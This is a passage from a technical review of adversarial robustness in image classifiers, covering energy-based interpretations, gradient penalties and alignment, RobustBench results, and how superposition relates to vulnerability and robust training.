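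Even images on the data manifold can be adversarial. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, cite several studies that found such examples. Their method searches for realistic images that change a standard classifier's answer. It measures distance with the internal features of robust networks because a search confined to the manifold can still end at an adversarial example.

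### Classifiers as energy functions

Srinivas and colleagues had a theoretical reason to compare a classifier's gradient with the score. A classifier computes one number for each class, called a *logit*, and turns the logits f_y(x) into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, observed that the same logits can also define a probability distribution over images and labels together:

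p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. E(x, y) = −f_y(x) is called the *energy* of an image with label y, and low energy means high probability. Summing over the labels gives the energy of the image alone, E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x)). Since Z does not depend on x, the gradient of a logit is the gradient of log p(x, y), which is the score for class y. If the distribution were accurate, an ordinary saliency map would show how to make the image a more typical member of its class.

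Ordinary training does nothing to make the distribution p(x) accurate, because adding the same function of x to every logit changes p(x) and the gradients but not the predictions. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained a network called JEM both to classify images and to assign high probability to real ones. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network, and generated recognisable images.

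Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, argue that adversarial training has the side effect of making the energy E(x, y) low and flat around real images over many updates. The cross-entropy loss equals E(x, y) − E(x), so an attack that increases the loss tends to find a nearby image with high energy for the correct label. The training update then lowers the energy of that image. Zhu and colleagues measured both steps during 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. The attacks consistently raised E(x, y) and the updates lowered it, but the updates did not change E(x) in a consistent direction. Images generated by following the gradient of E(x, y) alone looked better than images generated by following the gradient of the full loss.

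If this explanation is right, any method that raises the energy near real images and then trains the model to lower it should give the model some generative ability. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training ordinary classifiers on images with random noise. At a noise level of 24/255, the classifiers generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. At 8/255, the objects were hard to recognise, although accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same. Random noise seldom points in the direction that raises the energy fastest, which would explain why it has to be larger than an adversarial perturbation.

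Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared the energies of CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions across six kinds of training. These included TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images; SADA-JEM, a later version of JEM; and their own method, EB-JDAT, which directly reduces the energy gap between the two kinds of image.

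| Training | Mean energy gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

The ordering is perfect, but the energy gap is almost a measure of robustness itself. The energy is minus the correct logit, so the gap is how much the attack lowers that logit. Scaling down all of a network's logits also shrinks the gap, without changing the network's decisions. The result for JEM is more informative. Training it to model the data explicitly gave it useful generative gradients, but it withstood only 7% of the attacks. Learning the distribution of images is therefore not enough for robustness, at least when it is learned as approximately as in JEM.

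Jiang and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 68.76% for EB-JDAT under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 66.12% under PGD if both describe the same network and attack limit, because AutoAttack is normally the stronger test.

### The set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept

The experiments so far examine gradients at or near real images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class, which they define as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability exceeds 0.9.

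They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, since the samples spread equally in two directions. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d), so in high dimensions the two distances are almost always nearly equal. This method gives only a lower bound unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d.

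For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters. Samples from these sets looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, although they weren't trained to have them. In the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150, still far above the values of 10 and 24 for real images. The dimension also varied between classes. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had participation ratios from about 1,400 for dogs to about 3,000 for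 frogs, and none of its samples were recognisable. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the samples for horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that high dimension causes adversarial examples. A class's set fills more of the input space as its dimension rises, so it comes closer to any given image. In their toy model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images, and the main term in the squared distance from a random point is (3072 − d)/6. This equals 2 for d = 3,060, 470 for d = 250 and 510 for d = 10. By this model, the most robust networks have already gained most of the available distance, so it gives little reason to think that the remaining gap in dimension keeps them vulnerable.

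The causal claim has other problems. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so an image just above the threshold stays above it after a slight change to any pixel. Strictly, the set of images above the threshold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, and the estimates describe how the samples spread out, which depends on the sampling method. For a fragile network, a short walk from random noise passes the threshold and ends at an image that is still mostly noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires a longer walk, which leaves less of the original noise. A low participation ratio may therefore result partly from robustness at noise images.

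The 90% threshold also selects different kinds of inputs for different networks. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks often give 95% or more. Inputs that reach 90% therefore look unusually typical for a robust network but are ordinary for a standard one. The correlation also may not hold for networks with gradient masking, whose gradients mislead attacks. Salvatore and colleagues left these networks out because sampling from them would have taken too much computation.

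The starting point also affects the images. Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures from their ImageNet network by starting from blurry samples of the target class. The CIFAR-10 network with 43.2% robust accuracy produced no recognisable pictures when the starting point was uniform noise. The networks and data sets differ, but the contrast suggests that a moderately robust network's gradient follows the structure of the data mainly near real images.

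## Experiments that shape the gradient and then measure robustness

Comparing robust and standard networks cannot show which of their differences causes the robustness. Several groups have therefore trained networks to have a particular kind of gradient, where possible without adversarial examples, and then attacked them to measure their robustness.

### Penalties on the size of the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that noisy saliency maps and adversarial vulnerability were two signs of one fault. Methods such as SmoothGrad clean up the map, but they may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. Ross and Doshi-Velez changed the network instead, by minimising

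ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

Ross and Doshi-Velez used double backpropagation, the penalty that Etmann and colleagues later used, to train small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They then measured accuracy under one-step gradient-sign attacks. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, and at large perturbations they generally did better than adversarially trained ones. But the researchers concede that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which use the attacked network's own gradients. Because of this, and because one-step attacks are weak, the experiment is poor evidence of worst-case robustness, though it is good evidence of resistance to adversarial examples made for other networks.

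They also studied how the attacked images looked to people. Eleven participants each saw 30 digits altered by stronger, iterative attacks and named the most plausible digit for each. On MNIST, participants chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the images that had fooled a penalised network and 2.0% of those that had fooled a standard one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study is only suggestive, because a related comparison of how often participants found the network's mistake unreasonable gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

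Later attempts to use such penalties on large data sets gave disappointing results. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the choice of activation function was largely to blame. They minimised

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts ε to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order formula for the worst loss under an ℓ∞ attack. They applied it to Swin-B, a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, using only unaltered photographs. They then attacked the network with AutoAttack, which includes one attack that needs no gradients.

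| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| adversarial (three-step PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at ε = 4/255, using 63% of the computing time. The gap in accuracy widens as ε grows, as expected for a penalty that uses the gradient only at the image itself. The result also passed checks for gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adversarial examples generated on the adversarially trained network were less effective than attacking the penalized network directly.

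The penalty worked much better with a smooth activation function. In a ResNet-50, it gave a robust accuracy of 6.8% with ReLU and 30.0% with GELU, which is smooth. The derivatives used in training do not reflect the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. For adversarial training, switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy only from 31.6% to 32.6%.

One-step adversarial training collapsed on Swin-B, with 52% accuracy against the one-step attack but under 10% against 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse, although the two objectives are the same to first order. Training can therefore work using the gradient only at the image, at least in a network with smooth activations. A plausible reason for the difference is that one-step training can lower its loss by curving the loss surface so that the step ends at a point of low loss, whereas the penalty discourages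 a large gradient in any direction.

### Penalties on departures from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the threat model:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

No allowed perturbation δ can then change the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. If the linear part is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.3. The training objective penalises both parts:

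ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation that departs most from the line. Finding δ* takes a few gradient steps, so this method does examine perturbed inputs during training. It is therefore a less clean test of the gradient's role than a penalty computed on unaltered images.

Qin and colleagues first measured γ in WideResNets trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. With one or two PGD steps per update, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. They then trained with the γ penalty alone, setting μ to zero, and reached 44.5% robust accuracy with two PGD steps.

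Penalising γ alone can work because the cross-entropy loss never falls below zero. Near a correctly classified image the loss is already low, so a steep downward slope must soon flatten out, and flattening is a departure from linearity. If p is the probability of the correct class, Qin and colleagues show that

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p)

up to the error of a quadratic approximation. For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the linear part is at most 0.33. Low curvature and a small gradient are independent properties of functions in general, but for this loss the first limits the second.

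The strength of the attack changed the ranking of the methods. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an adversarially trained WideResNet kept 55.3% accuracy and the linearised network kept 55.0% under an attack that targeted whichever wrong class currently scored highest. Under an attack that tried every wrong class in turn, the adversarially trained network fell to 49.8% and the linearised one to 52.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, a linearised ResNet-152 reached 47.0% after 7 hours of training, while adversarial training reached 39.7% after 36 hours. That comparison used only the first 1,000 test images and the weaker attack, because trying all 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, every method stayed below 8%.

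### Training the direction of the gradient

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, left the length of the gradient free and trained its direction. They minimised

ℓ(x) + λ · Σₖ (1 − cos(∇fₖ(x), gₖ(x)))

The sum runs over all classes, fₖ is the network's score for class k, and gₖ(x) is a target direction that should make x look more like that class. Since nobody knows the correct direction, they tried four sources of targets:

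- *one image*: the direction from x to a single training image of class k, chosen arbitrarily and used for every x;
- *class mean*: the direction from x to the average of all training images of the class;
- *nearest neighbour*: the direction from x to the closest image in a limited sample of the class, measured by pixel distance;
- *diffusion score*: ∇log p(x | k) − ∇log p(x), which a diffusion model estimates.

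The diffusion target is the gradient of the optimal classifier, which equals the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. Srinivas and colleagues used the class-conditional score alone as a proxy for this gradient. Estimating the gradient requires a medium noise level, because the two scores are almost equal at low noise and no longer depend on the image at high noise.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT), both trained from scratch. The attack was AutoAttack, with perturbation limits of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

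| Training | ResNet unaltered | ResNet ℓ2 | ResNet ℓ∞ | ViT unaltered | ViT ℓ2 | ViT ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| diffusion score | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
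| adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
| adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Every target made the ResNet far more robust than standard training did, even though training used no adversarial examples. The diffusion target nearly matched ℓ∞ adversarial training under the ℓ2 attack, but not under the ℓ∞ attack. Ganz and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity favours ℓ2 robustness because it measures Euclidean angles. Increasing λ made the gradients look better aligned and the network more robust.

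The effect also appeared with other data and architectures. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target gave 43.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the diffusion target gave 8.2% and adversarial training gave 14.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose from below 1% to 42.0% with VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections, and to 36.0% with MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

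The transformer results complicate the conclusion that alignment brings robustness. Ganz and colleagues judged by eye that the three simpler targets gave the transformer better-aligned gradients than standard training did, yet its ℓ∞ robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed at about 0.2% or less. It did gain some ℓ2 robustness, so the gradients were relevant, but they were not a reliable sign of ℓ∞ robustness.

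Training the gradient to point towards one arbitrary image per class also worked surprisingly well on the ResNet. This target doesn't depend on the input image, so moving a photograph of a horse towards a fixed photograph of a ship superimposes a faint ship and fades the horse. The nearest-neighbour target adapts to each image but gave less robustness, which is the reverse of what one would expect if perceptual quality produced the robustness.

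The diffusion target was better than the other three, but the comparison does not separate the effect of its perceptual quality from that of the penalty's strength. Ganz and colleagues chose the best λ separately for each target, and a larger λ itself increased robustness. For the ResNet, the best λ was 1.5 with diffusion targets and 0.2 with the others. For the transformer, it was 3 with diffusion targets and 0.1 with the others.

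Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a cruder target on ImageNet, a map of the edges in the image. They trained the network to align the gradient of a likely class's score with this map, again without constraining the gradient's length. Swin-B reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robust accuracy from adversarial training, and 76.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

Two variants of the edge experiment failed. When the researchers used the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the class score, training did not converge. When they used the saliency map, training converged and the gradients came to resemble the image, but the network did not become robust. It had learned a gradient whose sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels. A saliency map does not show these flips because it takes absolute values.

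### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular defence. The following table combines the results above with figures from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table as of April 2026. All the results use AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, but the networks differ greatly in size.

| Training | Network | Unaltered | Under attack |
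|---|---|---|---|
| current leader | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| linearity penalty (Qin and colleagues) | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| gradient penalty (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | PreActResNet-18 | 77.74% | 39.60% |
| curvature penalty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
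| diffusion targets (Ganz and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 78.56% | 23.97% |

The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained on 300 million synthetic images and still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* appeared in June 2026. Perfect robust accuracy is probably unattainable, because some attacks alter the image so much that people no longer recognise the original class. Human robust accuracy is about 90%, according to the 2024 study.

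For the other threat models, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the highest AutoAttack scores on RobustBench. The highest for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is 87.28%, and the diffusion target's 55.39% is far below it. The highest for ImageNet at 4/255 is 62.12%, and the gap to the gradient penalty's 51.58% is much smaller. The CIFAR-100 leader reaches 42.66% at 8/255, about five times the result for diffusion targets.

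RobustBench also shows that some of the adversarially trained networks in these comparisons were weak. Ganz and colleagues added their alignment loss to TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10 and raised its robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%, but RobustBench lists a TRADES network with the same architecture at 53.1%. The improvement may not carry over to a well-tuned network. The transformer they used for comparison reached 24.6%, while adversarially trained transformers on the leaderboard reach 57.6%. Those transformers are too large for a fair comparison with a small one trained from scratch, but they show that adversarial training itself does not limit transformers to such low accuracy.

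### What the interventions identify

Ganz and colleagues conclude that the connection between alignment and robustness holds in both directions, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat the edge experiment as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the researchers controlled the training loss, and changing the loss changes every weight in the network, so the robustness could come from any of the resulting changes.

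Several properties changed together in these experiments. In Swin-B, the penalty on gradient size lowered the average norm of the Hessian from about a million to 0.79, close to the 0.75 of adversarial training, although the objective contains no curvature term. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that curvature and gradient size rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one as an image was moved in the direction of an attack. This probably explains much of the remaining gap in robust accuracy. In a two-dimensional example with all the data on a line, Ganz and colleagues found that training gradients to point towards nearest neighbours moved the decision boundary away from the data and raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 75.5%. The experiment cannot separate the aligned gradient, the wider margin and the robustness, because they appeared together.

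The one-image target has an explanation that does not involve perception. Suppose that the gradient of every class score pointed exactly from x to a fixed image rₖ. A score with this property is

fₖ(x) = −½‖x − rₖ‖²

since its gradient is rₖ − x. A classifier with these scores picks the class whose fixed image is nearest, and its boundaries are flat. With r₁ = (0, 0), r₂ = (10, 0) and x = (2, 3), the boundary is the line halfway between the two fixed images, at a distance of 3 from x. The classifier would be just as hard to attack if r₁ and r₂ were abstract patterns. It would also classify photographs poorly, because pixel distance is a crude guide to what they show, so a trained network has to compromise between this function and accuracy. On this reading, the target helps because it describes a simple, slowly varying function. Training towards smooth patterns unrelated to the classes would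 test the idea, but none of the four sources of targets does this.

Aligning the class gradients does not guarantee robustness. Suppose two class scores have gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1). Adding the same function, with gradient (10, 0), to both scores leaves every decision unchanged but gives gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), each of which has a cosine of 0.995 with the direction (10, 0). The difference between them is still (0, 2). The edge target allows this solution because it is the same for every class, so a network could satisfy the edge loss almost perfectly and remain as fragile as before. Swin-B did become more robust, but this depended on the solution that training found and was not guaranteed by the loss.

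For the same reason, the edge target does not test perceptual alignment in the usual sense. Following a gradient that points along the edges would strengthen a dog's outlines whatever the target class, and would not turn the dog into a cat. The edge-trained network's robust accuracy was 21 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, even though its saliency maps correlated slightly more with the edges (0.61 against 0.56).

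On a single image, a small gradient is no more conclusive evidence of robustness than an aligned one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against a standard ResNet-50, and the attack failed on 0.25% of the images. On those images, the loss gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.03, probably because the network was extremely confident. A robust ResNet-50 averaged 11.8 on the images it defended successfully. AutoAttack then fooled the standard network on every image.

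The experiments show that training on unaltered images with a suitable gradient loss can produce substantial robustness, up to nine-tenths of what adversarial training achieves on ImageNet. They do not show that networks with aligned gradients are robust in general. The transformer with simple targets and the network with edge-like saliency maps are exceptions. Another is Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, an earlier defence that trained gradients to resemble images, which RobustBench lists at 0.26% robust accuracy.

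## Studies of features and circuits inside robust networks

The experiments so far treat a network as a function that turns an input into class scores. Other research examines the network's internal representations. Much of it tests whether *superposition* makes networks both hard to interpret and easy to attack. If so, robust training could make a network more interpretable by reducing superposition.

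### More features than dimensions

For each input, the neurons in a layer produce a list of numbers, called activations, that define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many researchers assume that each *feature* of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, corresponds to a direction in this space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress several features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct them. When most inputs contained all the features, a network with two neurons represented the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from most inputs, the network represented more features than it had neurons by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

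Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents five features by directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. Each neuron then responds to several unrelated features, so its activation has no single meaning. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the five readouts are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

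The last four are *interference*. The networks of Elhage and colleagues can remove it by subtracting a constant from each readout and applying ReLU. Subtracting 0.31 leaves 0.69 for the first feature and 0 for the others. This works as long as few features occur together. But if only the second and fifth features are present, the output is 0.31 for the first feature and 0 for all the others, including the two that are present.

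An attacker can exploit the same overlaps with small changes. While the first output is above zero, its gradient with respect to the strengths of the five features is the list of readouts above. Without overlap, the gradient would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). An attacker who can change each strength by up to 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.1 without overlap, but by up to 0.32 with it, because the interference terms add up.

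The example also suggests why superposition would make attributions noisy. The gradient is faithful, but it is hard for a person to interpret because it gives weight to four features unrelated to the first.

### Evidence that overlap makes networks vulnerable

*Toy Models of Superposition* was the first to propose a link between superposition and adversarial examples. The researchers tested it by attacking their small networks with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks often failed because most ReLU outputs were stuck at zero, a case of gradient masking, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

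The five-feature example shows why one would expect this. The squares of the five gradient entries add up to 2.5, the number of features per dimension, and the sum equals this number for any set of unit vectors spread evenly through a space. The largest squared error an ℓ2 attack can cause in one readout therefore grows in proportion to this number, unless ReLU clips it.

Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, but noted that it would explain several known facts. Robust networks would be less accurate because they represent fewer features, and more interpretable because those features overlap less. Adversarial examples would transfer between networks if the data determined which features overlap.

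In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the test with an attack that adds a little noise to the input and then follows the gradient. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, each sharing one dimension. Vulnerability therefore depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

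Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, so this experiment does not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide the effect of superposition, because fewer ReLU outputs are active when features are rare, which leaves an attack less to exploit.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled superposition by changing the network's width instead. In their artificial task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers and computes the class scores from them. The researchers could recompute the correct label after an attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if that label had not changed.

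None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes while keeping the number of dimensions, m, fixed. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

The task almost guarantees the first result, because a network with enough dimensions can add up the evidence exactly, so its answer changes only when the correct label does. No such rule determines the label of a photograph, and a network can misclassify photographs for reasons unrelated to overlapping classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

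They also compared PGD perturbations with the theoretically best ones. To raise the score of class t relative to class s, the best ℓ2 perturbation points along

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_t and w_s are the weights that compute the two scores. The average cosine between the two kinds of perturbation was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the network's size. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an effective gradient attack on any linear classifier has to follow this direction, whether or not the features overlap. Overlap changes what the direction looks like. When class directions are perpendicular, the best perturbation changes only the evidence for classes s and t. When they overlap, it also changes evidence for unrelated classes, which may be why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

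When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

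Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

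A high correlation is unsurprising in the narrowest networks. Each class score is a dot product with the activations of the narrow layer, so the prediction is accurate whenever an attack moves those activations roughly from one class's direction towards the other's, and in two dimensions there are few other ways to move them. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network was also only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the widest. But strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the number of dimensions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6. These correlations concern only the form that attacks take, so how much of the transformers' vulnerability comes from overlap remains unknown from them.

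*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that *monosemantic* features, which respond to a single concept, hold up better under input noise, wrong training labels and unfamiliar types of data. This support is indirect because none of these is a worst-case perturbation. Random interference partly cancels out, whereas an attacker would make it add up.

### Whether robust training reduces superposition

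If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this in small networks. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations whose norm was 80% of the input's.

Gorton and Lewis tested the prediction more thoroughly by training their small networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. For a given frequency of features, the robust networks had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often even less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest, which is further evidence that the arrangement of features matters.

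Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of network to find out which features adversarial training removes. The data had 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones stood for non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that a small perturbation can destroy. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. A standard network represented all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels. The features that the robust network kept also tended to form opposite pairs, the arrangement in which Gorton and Lewis had seen vulnerability dip.

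On this account, robust training reduces superposition because the network has fewer features left to represent. But the experiment makes the two groups of features very easy to separate. The attack limit was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1 to 1.4 for these data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack can therefore change the input by several times the size of any weak feature, so a network trained against such attacks gains little by representing it. The features of real images presumably form a continuum of strengths. The networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so "non-robust" here means only "weak", without the term's usual connection to a label. Elimadi also excluded very low and very high sparsity, because at those levels both kinds of network drop most features or keep them all.

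Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet with ℓ2 training limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of entries per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that these networks have less superposition, and could not think of another explanation.

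Robust networks respond less to fine detail, so their activations may vary in fewer directions. That would make the activations easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

The autoencoders also used more dictionary entries for attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 under PGD. Attacks that activate many interfering features would have this effect, but an autoencoder may also need more entries to describe activations unlike those it was trained on. One-step attacks raised the average only to 128, although they often fool standard networks too.

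Gorton and Lewis could test how robust training changes the features of a ResNet-18, but not how changing superposition affects robustness, because no method exists for changing superposition in a real network while leaving everything else alone. Their results therefore cannot show that fewer overlaps between features made the network robust.

### When the number of features rises

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They measured it by applying entropy to the output of a sparse autoencoder. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is

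F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is only 2.6, because the rare features count for less. In a layer with two neurons, superposition would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. A value above 1 means that the layer carries more than its neurons could hold without interference. In small networks with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

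Bereska and colleagues then trained fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s against PGD attacks of increasing size. The effect depended on how hard the task was relative to the size of the network. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. On MNIST, single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. The researchers call these situations *scarcity* and *abundance*, and suggest that under scarcity the network loses features in order to become robust, while under abundance it has room to add features that help it resist attacks.

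Both effects can occur in the same network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers disappeared in a network a quarter as wide.

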